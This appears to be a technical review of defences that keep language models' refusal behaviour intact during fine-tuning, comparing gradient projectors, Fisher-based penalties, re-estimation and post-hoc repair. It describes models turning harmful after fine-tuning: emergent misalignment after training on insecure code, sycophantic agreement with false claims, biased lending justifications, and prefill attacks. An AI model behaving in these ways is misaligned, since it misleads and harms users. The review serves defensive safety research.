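*A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) derives the first-order part of the change in BA, which is B·dA + dB·A. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) gives the remaining term for an ordinary gradient step, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Constraining only dA does not constrain dB·A.

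Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and let the protected input be x = (1, 1). The adapter's A starts at (1, 0) and its B at 0. The trainer projects every gradient of A so that A's response to x stays at 1, but leaves B unconstrained. Once B reaches 0.5, the adapter adds 0.5 to the layer's output on x, so the protected output changes even though A's response to x does not.

The trainer should have projected A itself. That turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), whose response to x is zero, so the adapter adds nothing on x for any value of B. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026), a continual-learning method, projects A this way after each optimiser update. GuardSpace gets the same result by training BAP instead of BA. *SPACE-LoRA* states that its guarantee covers one module at a time, not the whole network.

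Projecting the gradients of both factors, A and B, against a safety loss isn't enough either. Recomputing the safety gradients at every step removes the first-order harm but leaves the term dB·dA. A projector computed only once, at the start, can do much worse. Suppose safety depends on one entry of the product, equal to b × a, and both numbers start at zero. The entry's slope with respect to each of them is then zero, so the projector blocks nothing. If ten steps each raise a and b by 0.1, the entry goes from 0 to 1.

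Projecting the product's change directly is also complicated, because the result may not be a change that B and A can produce. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* proves that small changes in B and A can produce only certain changes in their product. If the projected change isn't one of these, approximating it with new values of B and A can put back some of the component that the projector removed.

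### GuardSpace over eight epochs

The closest thing to a test of a fixed projector over time is an experiment with GuardSpace. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters with and without the projector and measured attack success, the share of HEx-PHI's harmful requests that succeeded, during training. Attack success stayed near its floor for eight epochs (passes through the training data) with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven without it. The published version extends the curve to ten epochs, and the projected model still stays near the floor. The appendix places the rise without a projector after epoch seven.

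This is evidence against the idea that a fixed projector protects only briefly. The paper's training sets have 1,000 examples, so eight epochs are 1,000 steps at the batch size of 8 listed for the LoRA runs. The protection lasted at least as long as the unprotected model took to fail. The default projector also isn't derived from HEx-PHI, so the result doesn't simply restate the algebraic identity.

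Eight epochs on one task cannot rule out slower drift. Suppose attack success grew as the fourth power of training time and reached 20% at epoch 16. At epoch 8 it would be 20%/16, or 1.25%, which is about four of HEx-PHI's 330 requests, so the curve would look flat up to that point. Real attack success need not follow the KL divergence this closely, but the calculation shows that a short experiment could easily miss a t⁴ effect.

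Repeating the same 1,000 examples is also a weak way to lengthen the test. Once the model fits them, their gradients shrink and the weights may hardly move, so the later epochs test the projector little further. Plotting the results against the distance the weights have moved would be more informative than plotting them against epochs.

The experiment also does not isolate curvature coupling. By default, a tenth of the training examples in the paper are harmful. If that was true of these runs, the task gradient could have pushed towards unsafe answers from the first step, which would explain the rise seen without a projector even if the path did not bend. GuardSpace also blocks recorded layer inputs, so its success is little evidence of how long a projector built from Fisher eigenvectors would last.

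## Does the safety geometry move during fine-tuning, and does following it help?

The directions in weight space that most affect refusals rotate during fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they rotated by about 34 degrees over three successive fine-tunings. A defence that re-estimated these directions between fine-tunings scored five points higher on a 100-point safety scale than the same defence without re-estimation. Other researchers report that a model's safety geometry stays almost unchanged, but they measured different things, such as the loss on harmful text.

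A fixed projector still works after some changes in the geometry. Suppose it blocks one eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and the matching eigenvalue then grows tenfold. The model is now more sensitive along that direction, but this does no harm because the update has no component there. Rotation of the eigenvector is dangerous because part of it enters the space the projector leaves open. Growth in the eigenvalues of unblocked directions is also dangerous, since updates can already move along them.

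### Flatter after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then trained all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 steps. At each stage, they used 100 of the refusals to compute the sharpness of each weight matrix, which they define as the largest eigenvalue of its empirical Fisher matrix.

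The extra safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. The Alpaca training then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. Sharpness grew 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output. A control model trained on science questions instead of refusals went through the same Alpaca training. Its sharpness, measured on science questions, grew only 1.2-fold in the last down-projection.

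These results may be compatible with Springer and colleagues' argument that an aligned model's safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, although they appear to contradict it. "Sharp" can mean that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, or that they are large in absolute terms. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 0.01 makes a model a hundred times flatter but leaves their relative sizes the same, so its sensitivity can stay concentrated in the same few directions.

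Sharpness at the start was a poor guide to the harm that 25 steps of Alpaca training would do. According to the quadratic formula, eigenvalues a hundred times smaller should mean a hundredth of the harm from the same update. But the training raised the rate of successful attacks from 6.2% to 75.4% for the original model, from 0% to 59.6% for the version with extra safety training, and from 0% to 85.7% for a version with only 256 extra safety examples.

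Much of the pattern may reflect the model's confidence. In the earlier one-weight model, which refuses with probability p, the gradient on a refusal is 1 − p. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the squared gradient from 0.01 to 0.0001. Guo and colleagues computed sharpness on refusals from the safety training set itself, so training would have made those gradients small anyway. When fine-tuning makes the model less sure of the refusals, the gradients grow again. The renewed sharpness could therefore result from weakened refusals rather than cause them. But confidence alone doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, because a larger error at the output tends to increase the gradients in every layer.

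Guo and colleagues also argue that the last layer controls the switch from refusing to complying. They copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and compared the scores of refusing and complying words. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the model only normalises this output and converts it into word scores, so copying it is almost the same as copying the answer. The result would be much the same wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

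None of these measurements shows whether the sensitive directions turned, because they concern the size of the eigenvalues and not the eigenvectors.

### How far the sensitive directions turn

Guo, Wu and Yiu, a different team, measured the eigenvectors while testing their defence SafeAnchor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, for about 940 steps each. After each domain, they recomputed the Fisher matrix for the LoRA weights and compared its leading eigenvectors (about eight per layer) with the earlier ones.

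The cosine between the directions before and after each stage, averaged over the query matrices (part of the attention mechanism) in all 32 layers, was 0.91 for the medical training, 0.89 for the legal training that followed, and 0.87 for the final code training. From start to finish it was 0.82, and a related distance measure gives a typical angle of 34 degrees. Two random subspaces of this size would have a cosine of about 0.006, so the original directions clearly persisted. The team used the same 500 safety examples each time, so differences between samples can't explain the rotation.

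A projector computed before the medical training can miss part of a sensitive direction even if the original subspace largely persists. At a cosine of 0.82, about a third of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33) lies outside that subspace, where the projector doesn't block updates. In the quadratic approximation, an update confined to the unblocked part could do up to a third of the harm of an equally long update along the sensitive direction.

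The safety subspace may rotate more than the comparison shows, because SafeAnchor merges the old directions with the new ones after each domain, and the comparison appears to use the merged subspaces. For example, if the old subspace is a single direction and the new estimate points 30 degrees away, merging them and keeping the strongest component gives the direction halfway between, which is only 15 degrees from the old one.

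These angles also come from a model training under SafeAnchor's own constraint, so they show that sensitive directions can rotate even when updates are projected. Springer and colleagues' theorem covers only unconstrained training.

### Why other measurements look stable

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the loss landscape for harmful content. They fine-tuned three chat models on the Dolly instructions and computed the loss on each harmful example in HEx-PHI before and after. The correlations between the two sets of losses ranged from 0.992 to 0.995 with LoRA and from 0.852 to 0.990 with full fine-tuning. On five collections of ordinary text, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

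Such a high correlation is weak evidence about refusals. If the loss on every harmful example fell by 1, the correlation would still be exactly 1. Also, HEx-PHI consists of instructions, so the loss on its text mainly measures how well the model predicts the wording of harmful requests. A model can predict that wording equally well whether or not it would refuse the requests.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.994 after fine-tuning, when the model gave harmful answers to 24.7% of test prompts. After Bach and colleagues repaired the model, that share fell to 1.5%, but the correlation rose only to 0.996. Because the correlation barely differs between the unsafe model and the repaired one, it can't show that the geometry of refusals stayed the same.

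The researchers also compared the curvature of the loss surface before and after fine-tuning. They moved the weights of Llama-3-8B along two directions, computed the loss at 400 points and checked whether the surface curved in the same places. The curvature patterns differed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20.4% for ordinary instructions, where 0% means they were identical. With LoRA, the differences were 12.8% and 72.0%. This comparison measures something closer to what a projector depends on, but it covers only two directions out of billions and uses the same loss on harmful text.

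LSSF, a repair method presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 conference, derives its safety subspace from the weight change made by safety training. The paper reports that this subspace stays stable during fine-tuning. This result and SafeAnchor's can both be right, because the directions in which safety training moved the weights can differ from those in which the finished model is most fragile.

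Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues make a similar distinction for activations in *Feature Drift*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into recognisable concepts. They propose that the concepts found before fine-tuning remain relevant afterwards, but the model uses them differently. If so, behaviour can change a lot even though the directions representing the concepts stay the same.

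Measurements of the safety basin's size also appear to show a large change. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) estimated this size with VISAGE, a score that averages a model's safety under random weight changes. Training on 3,000 random Dolly examples lowered the score from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

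VISAGE is centred on the model's current weights, so the score can fall without the basin shrinking if fine-tuning moves the model closer to the basin's edge. The score also falls if the model at the centre is less safe, and the share of successful attacks on Qwen rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

Side by side, the measurements are:

| Measurement | Model and part | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
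| Largest Fisher eigenvalue on refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, last down-projection | 11.2 times as large |
| Leading Fisher eigenvectors on safety data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, query matrices in 32 layers | Cosine of 0.91 after one domain, 0.82 after three |
| Loss on each harmful text | Qwen2.5-7B, whole model, LoRA | Correlation of 0.994 |
| Curvature of that loss | Llama-3-8B, attention and feed-forward weights | 1.5% difference, or 12.8% with LoRA |
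| Safety under random weight changes | Qwen2.5-7B, whole model | VISAGE score down from 78.5 to 57.0 |

Only the second row directly measures the turning that could defeat a fixed projector built from Fisher eigenvectors.

### A direction set by earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (June 2026), Poppi and Lukas study where fine-tuning moves a model, rather than how sensitive the model is. They suggest that long early phases of training create dominant behaviours, and that safety training moves the model only a short distance from them. Later fine-tuning tends to move it back toward those behaviours, along the reversion direction.

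The cosine between the reversion direction and the change in activations rose from 0.43 to 0.65 by step 20 and was still 0.65 at step 100. This direction's share of the squared length of the activation change therefore rose from 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions, but this is a weak test because activation changes often concentrate in a few directions whatever the training data. A direction from an unrelated training phase would be a stricter comparison.

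Harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% when Poppi and Lukas blocked this direction, which is better evidence that it matters. But removing exactly this component of the activation change would have left a cosine of zero, and the final cosine was −0.21. The model had moved slightly the other way, further from its earlier behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement.

How to interpret the remaining 8.5% depends on how harmful the model was before fine-tuning. If it started at 0%, blocking prevented 10.5 of the 19 points of drift, or 55%, and movement in other directions would have to explain the rest. If it started at 5%, blocking prevented 75% of the drift, and if it started at 8.5%, all of it. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that theirs is the only safety direction.

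A direction defined before fine-tuning was still useful after 100 steps, which is some evidence that a fixed constraint can remain useful for that long. The fine-tuning path turned towards this direction early on, but that doesn't show that the sensitive directions moved.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a similar reversion direction in the weights by subtracting the aligned model's weights from the pretrained model's. They compared this direction with the gradients of individual training examples, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most. For the examples with the largest gradients, the cosines were 0.12 and 0.28 in two matrices of Qwen2.5-7B's last layer and about zero in the middle layers. The positive sign is puzzling because training moves weights against the gradient, so these examples would move the model away from its pretrained weights, unless the researchers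 had already reversed the gradient.

### Measuring the geometry once

Some methods measure the geometry once and use it to decide how freely each direction may change. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, splits the LoRA update into an alignment-critical part ΔW_A and a task part ΔW_T. It then adds this penalty to the task loss:

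λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖²

The factor λ_A sets the strength of the penalty. Das and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a matrix F that has the value 9 for one direction and 1 for another. Moving a distance of 1 in the first direction incurs nine times the penalty of moving the same distance in the second. Like AsFT's penalty, this one discourages movement without forbidding it. Further terms stabilise the task part and discourage overlap between the two parts.

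The penalty has the same form as the quadratic approximation of harm, so it relies on the flat-geometry assumption. A more basic problem is that the paper defines F using gradients of the task loss, not a safety loss, so its leading eigenvectors are the directions that matter most for the task. Penalising movement along them protects refusals only if refusals depend on the same directions.

Das and colleagues report that even small updates along these directions made the model refuse less reliably, so there is some overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions they tested strengthened both useful and harmful learning, which may explain this. A penalty on the most influential directions could therefore preserve safety by limiting learning in general.

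AlignGuard-LoRA reduced alignment drift by up to 50% compared with ordinary LoRA. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was within a few points of full fine-tuning's. The method uses extra compute to calculate and decompose F, then to evaluate the added terms during training.

WSR-Tune, the method from Kim and colleagues, also measures its geometry only once. Before fine-tuning, it computes its new coordinates and the set it will freeze, and it never updates either. It requires no safety data during fine-tuning.

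The benefit of WSR-Tune varied with the model. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on GSM8K, it lowered the average rate of successful attacks from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. Ordinary training had left Gemma-2-9B fairly safe, so WSR-Tune had less to prevent and lowered the rate only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

WSR-Tune's coordinates can go out of date during training because they describe the inputs that harmful prompts produced at each layer of the original model. WSR-Tune leaves about 90% of the coordinates trainable, so changes in early layers can alter the inputs to later layers. An exact null-space projector in every trained layer prevents this for its recorded inputs. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether recomputing the coordinates during training would help.

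### Updating between successive fine-tunings

SafeAnchor is for models fine-tuned several times in a row. It projects the task gradient and adds a KL penalty that discourages changes to the model's answers on the 500 safety examples. After each domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%, it retrains the model briefly on safety data. It then re-estimates the subspace.

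Guo, Wu and Yiu combined three tests into one safety score: the refusal rate on harmful prompts, truthfulness, and lack of bias. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 91.4. Its scores after successive domains were:

| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.3 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
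| Science | 24.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

After three domains, the average task score was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with ordinary LoRA. The full procedure took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA. When the order of the first three domains changed, the final safety score varied only from 83.9 to 85.2.

SafeAnchor still lost about two points per domain, and the losses didn't grow as the sequence went on. If the remaining harm had followed a fourth-power law throughout, the fifth domain would have done far more damage than the first. The steady losses are only weak evidence against such a law, because SafeAnchor kept updating its subspace and also used a KL penalty and safety retraining to counter drift.

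The monitoring results are hard to reconcile with these scores. The paper sets the retraining threshold at 86.8, which is 95% of 91.4, and reports that two of the five runs recovered to an average of 89.0 after the code training. But the final average over all five runs was 85.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The monitor and the table must use different scales, although the paper gives both the same starting value.

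Bach, Nguyen and colleagues handle successive fine-tunings without a safety subspace. From each training batch, their method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The selection uses the current weights, so it adapts at every step. After four tasks, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% after ordinary training and 11.8% with random selection.

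The method needs no safety data, but it must compute a separate gradient for about two-thirds of the examples and then discards most of them. Examples with large gradients were often short-answer tasks, where the expected answer is very different from the chat model's usual long reply. Leaving them out also limits what the model learns, so the method may suit a company that wants a general adjustment better than one that needs short answers.

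### Repairing the model afterwards

Bach and colleagues use curvature to restore safety after fine-tuning. They want to raise the loss on harmful text while raising the task loss as little as possible. If g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H describes the curvature of the task loss, their update is

Δθ = H⁻¹g

followed by scaling to control its size. (The printed algorithm has a minus sign here, which would teach the model the harmful text, so it is probably a mistake.)

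Suppose a model has two weights, with task curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the gradient of the loss on harmful text is g = (1, 1). Then H⁻¹g = (0.01, 1), so the update moves almost entirely along the second weight, which matters little for the task. To first order, this update raises the loss on harmful text by 1.01, and the curvature adds about 0.5 to the task loss. An ordinary gradient step with the same effect on harmful text would be (0.505, 0.505), which adds about 12.9 to the task loss.

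The repair uses curvature to protect the task while it changes how the model treats harmful text. A safety projector does the reverse, protecting safety while the model learns the task. The repair also doesn't need the original safety directions to stay fixed, because it estimates curvature in the model being repaired at the start of each of three rounds.

A full curvature matrix would be far too large to compute, so the researchers approximate its inverse from ten pairs of weight and gradient changes. The procedure uses 306 harmful prompts as well as examples from the task. They tested the results on 382 different harmful prompts:

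| Model | Harmful answers: original | After LoRA | After repair | Dolly loss: original | After LoRA | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The repair removed most of the harmful answers but undid roughly 8% to 14% of the improvement in task loss. It was less complete after full fine-tuning, where harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2-7B.

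The repair also worked less well against attackers who supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. These attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time on the original Llama-3.1-8B, 78.4% on the fine-tuned model, and 63.0% on the repaired model. The repair therefore did more to restore the model's initial refusal than to restore its ability to stop once it had begun to comply.

Guo and colleagues used a much simpler repair, retraining their weakened models on a few safety examples. Ten safety examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General test scores mostly held up, though one model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question benchmark. Bach and colleagues compared their method with several defences but not with this kind of brief retraining, so their results don't show that repair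 needs curvature.

### Does re-estimating the projector help?

Among these methods, only SafeAnchor comes with a comparison between a subspace estimated once and one updated later. It covers the first three domains. In the table, each version down to the complete method adds to or adjusts the one above it:

| Version | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full-strength projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
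| Projection strength adjusted by layer | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With the KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With monitoring (complete method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Complete method without re-estimation | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Ordinary LoRA reduced safety by 47.8 points. The reduction was 11.3 points when the method estimated the subspace only once, and 6.2 points with the complete method, which re-estimates it. The single estimate and the method's other components together prevented about three-quarters of the loss, and re-estimation raised this to 87%. The five-point gain from re-estimation is much larger than the variation between the five runs, and it didn't reduce the task score.

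The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking. Re-estimating the Fisher matrix may have changed how strongly SafeAnchor projected each layer, as well as which directions it blocked. The monitor could also have triggered different amounts of retraining in the two versions. Since the safety score includes truthfulness and bias, some of the gain may be unrelated to refusals.

The SafeAnchor result also doesn't test tracking within a single fine-tuning run. SafeAnchor kept its subspace fixed for about 940 steps at a time, and only the subspace updates after medicine and law could affect the final model. The result supports re-estimating a projector before a new fine-tuning task, but it is unknown whether re-estimating it every few steps would help.

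Another row casts doubt on how well the subspace captures safety. Full-strength projection was 2.8 points less safe than the adjusted version, which allows some movement along the supposedly dangerous directions. If those directions were the main source of harm, blocking them completely should have been at least as safe. The stricter constraint may have made the model move further in other harmful directions to learn the task, or it may have lowered the truthfulness part of the score.

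The comparison with SafeGrad doesn't show whether re-estimation helps either. The original SafeGrad method recomputes its safety gradient at every step, yet SafeGrad scored 67.4, well below the 80.1 for SafeAnchor without re-estimation. But the methods differ in other ways, since SafeGrad protects one direction, while SafeAnchor protects about eight per layer and also uses monitoring and retraining. Guo, Wu and Yiu also write that they recomputed SafeGrad's gradient "per domain step", which may mean only once per domain.

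Re-estimating the safety geometry during fine-tuning takes too long only if it is done very often. SafeAnchor's Fisher estimate took 12.4 minutes, and training on one domain took just over two hours. Re-estimating at every step would take about eight days per domain, but doing it every 100 steps would add less than two hours. Using 100 safety examples instead of 500 should cut the time for each estimate to about a fifth, and it lowered the safety score only from 85.2 to 83.1.

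## Do the results hold for other prompts, other harms and fairer comparisons?

GuardSpace's projector also protects against harmful prompts outside its sample, as long as the sample contains a couple of hundred prompts. The projector does not guarantee protection against harms that appear in answers to harmless questions. When other researchers compared published defences, gradient projection sometimes did well, while Safe LoRA and AsFT did worse than in their original papers.

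### How many protected prompts are enough?

Zhang and colleagues built GuardSpace projectors from different numbers of prompts and used each to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K. With 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%. Above about 220 prompts, it levelled off at 4% to 6%. Task accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

An exact projector preserves how the model begins its answer to every prompt in the sample, however small the sample is. The 24.8% harmful score therefore mainly reflects how poorly 120 prompts represent the harmful requests in the test. Ordinary LoRA scored 56.0%, so projection based on even this small sample prevented more than half of the drift.

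A larger sample of harmful prompts could help by covering more kinds of harmful request, as Zhang and colleagues expect. It could also help by blocking more directions, whatever the prompts are about. At 20 tokens per prompt, 120 prompts leave at least 1,696 of a layer's 4,096 input directions unused, but 220 prompts can use them all, so the adapter may have only weakly used directions left. The harmful score fell over the same range. Building projectors from equal numbers of harmless prompts would show how much of the fall depends on what the prompts ask for.

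The source of the prompts mattered little. Projectors built from 520 prompts gave a lower harmful score and higher accuracy than AsFT, whether the prompts came from AdvBench, OR-Bench, the set labelled RealToxicityPrompts or a mixture of the three. But all three sets contain written requests that test whether a model refuses, so moving from one to another is a much easier test than moving to a different kind of harm.

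Adapter size mattered more. The harmful score stayed low when GuardSpace trained 128 to 512 components per matrix but jumped at 1,024. The algebraic identity holds for an adapter of any size, so the jump must come from inputs that the identity doesn't cover exactly, such as new prompts or later tokens of the answer.

### Constraining weights and activations together

In April 2026, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argued that constraining only weights or only activations cannot preserve safety. Its method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), combines a null-space projector with a penalty on changes in safety-related activations.

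The argument starts with one layer, which multiplies its input h₀ by its weights W₀. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the result changes by

W₀Δh + ΔW·h₀ + ΔW·Δh

The paper drops the last term as too small to matter and treats the other two, ΔW·h₀ and W₀Δh, as independent sources of harm. A weight constraint can remove ΔW·h₀, but W₀Δh remains if the activations shift. An activation constraint can keep Δh near zero on a sample of prompts, but changes to the weights can still alter the model's answers to other prompts.

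However, the two sources are not independent. If every trained layer has an exact projector, no layer's input changes on a protected prompt, so all three terms are zero. The objection holds for prompts outside the sample and for models in which some trained matrices have no projector. The dropped term also matters in those cases, because the projector cancels ΔW·h₀ but not ΔW·Δh.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the change in a layer's output. This limit is small only if ΔW and Δh are both small, but the actual change can be small even when the limit is large. With an exact projector, for example, ΔW can be very large and still have no effect on a protected prompt.

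CWAC trains all the model's weights but applies its projector only to the down-projection matrix in the feed-forward blocks of the intermediate layers. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix holds about 22% of a layer's weights. The attention matrices and the rest of the feed-forward block can change freely, so the inputs to the constrained matrices can shift even on protected prompts. The published algorithm also projects the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, which rescales the projected gradient and can break the constraint.

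The activation penalty can partly compensate for this. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refuses. They chose the 100 features most relevant to safety and recorded their values on held-out harmful prompts. The penalty during fine-tuning is proportional to the squared change in those values. It is computed from the current weights at every step, so it responds to drift caused by changes in any matrix, including those without a projector.

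By default, the researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples. Averaged over sentiment labels, news topics and GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 52.5% after ordinary training, 18.9% with AsFT and 10.8% with CWAC. CWAC's average accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary training for all four models tested. A separate set of runs tested the two parts of the method, with these average harmful scores:

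| Model | Ordinary training | Projector only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

(The table averages the three task scores. The paper's own average for Llama-2-7B with the projector only, 17.8%, doesn't match its task scores.)

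The projector alone prevented most of the drift, even though it left most of the weights free. Adding the penalty lowered the harmful score by a further 2 to 7 points on three models. On Mistral-7B, the projector alone was safer than the full method on all three tasks. Combining the constraints therefore often helps, but these results don't show that it is necessary.

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Llama-2-7B to 70.8% on GSM8K, compared with 24.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 36.2% in Kim and colleagues'. The higher-scoring run trained all the weights on more data, which should help, but probably not that much. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Mistral-7B scored 64.5% after ordinary training and 90.7% with CWAC. There is no obvious reason a safety constraint would add 26 points, so the ordinary run may have gone badly.

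CWAC also becomes less effective at higher learning rates. Its harmful score rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to 0.0001, compared with 80% for ordinary training at that rate.

### Harm in answers to harmless questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

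A projector built from harmful requests doesn't cover this failure, because the questions that reveal it are harmless. A designer could add ordinary questions to the protected prompts, but these are far more varied than harmful requests, and protecting them all would leave the adapter little room to learn.

A standard harmful score can also miss harms specific to one job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about discriminatory lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair of the weights raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original level, but 91.7% of the lending answers were still biased. (The percentages fit a test of 24 lending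 prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.)

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a subspace constraint can prevent emergent misalignment. To find the subspace, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a careful speaker, and compared the activations. Because the answers were identical, the differences reflected the supposed speaker. The subspaces from four unrelated subject areas, each four-dimensional, had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

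Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But when Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradients instead, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it.

The CWAC argument suggests a possible reason for the difference. Even if weight updates can't write into a subspace, the existing weights still can. When other layers change the inputs, the term W₀Δh can move the activations within that subspace. Removing the subspace from the activations prevents this.

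The successful version had a serious drawback because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a possible cause. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and on unrelated test questions in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap between the subspaces. If the narrow and broad behaviours depend on the same directions, a projector can't remove one and keep the other.

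Nadaf also measured how the first training step affects the model's preference for misaligned answers. For individual questions, this measurement predicted how much the preference would change over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The movement therefore began with a first-order overlap, without the path needing to bend. But the overlap is a poor guide to which data are dangerous, since the cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction.

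*BLOCK-EM* (2026) offers some evidence on how long a fixed constraint remains effective. The method identifies internal features that control misaligned behaviour and discourages training from strengthening them. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the training task, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. Critics of fixed projectors predict this kind of failure, but BLOCK-EM constrains features, so the result doesn't test an exact projector on every trained layer.

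### Projection against simpler methods

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared gradient projection and Safe LoRA with simpler ways to prevent unwanted side effects of training. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, and a good method had to let the model learn that advice while still answering general questions safely. Each method that needed safety data could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

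Mixing these examples into the training data made the model slightly less aligned. Giving them more weight improved its general answers but weakened learning of the medical task. The best balance between the two came from a KL penalty, which kept the model close to its original answers on the 300 examples, and from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Gradient projection did less well than either method, and Safe LoRA did worst in the plotted comparison.

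The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers trained Gemma-2B on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. After training, the model was better at maths but more willing to confirm false claims, even when it could give the right answer on its own. The safety data were corrections to false claims about capital cities.

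Here gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and low sycophancy. This test may have been easier for it than the medical one, because a model can calculate a divisor without agreeing with the user, whereas giving bad medical advice is itself a form of misalignment. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method.

Safe LoRA did so badly on sycophancy that Azarbal and colleagues left it off the plot. They suggest that the difference between a chat model and its base model may point towards refusing harmful requests, but not away from sycophancy, which chat training probably increases. Staying close to that direction could then preserve the sycophancy a developer wants to avoid.

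Coverage was also a problem in the sycophancy experiment. Only corrections about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on divisor questions, while those on more distant subjects didn't help. The researchers saw something similar when they taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. Changing the rule for words about positive emotions made the model forget the rule for every other category. Adding examples with a single food word restored the rule for that word but barely helped with other foods. A sample of protected prompts could leave similar gaps if it misses whole kinds of harm.

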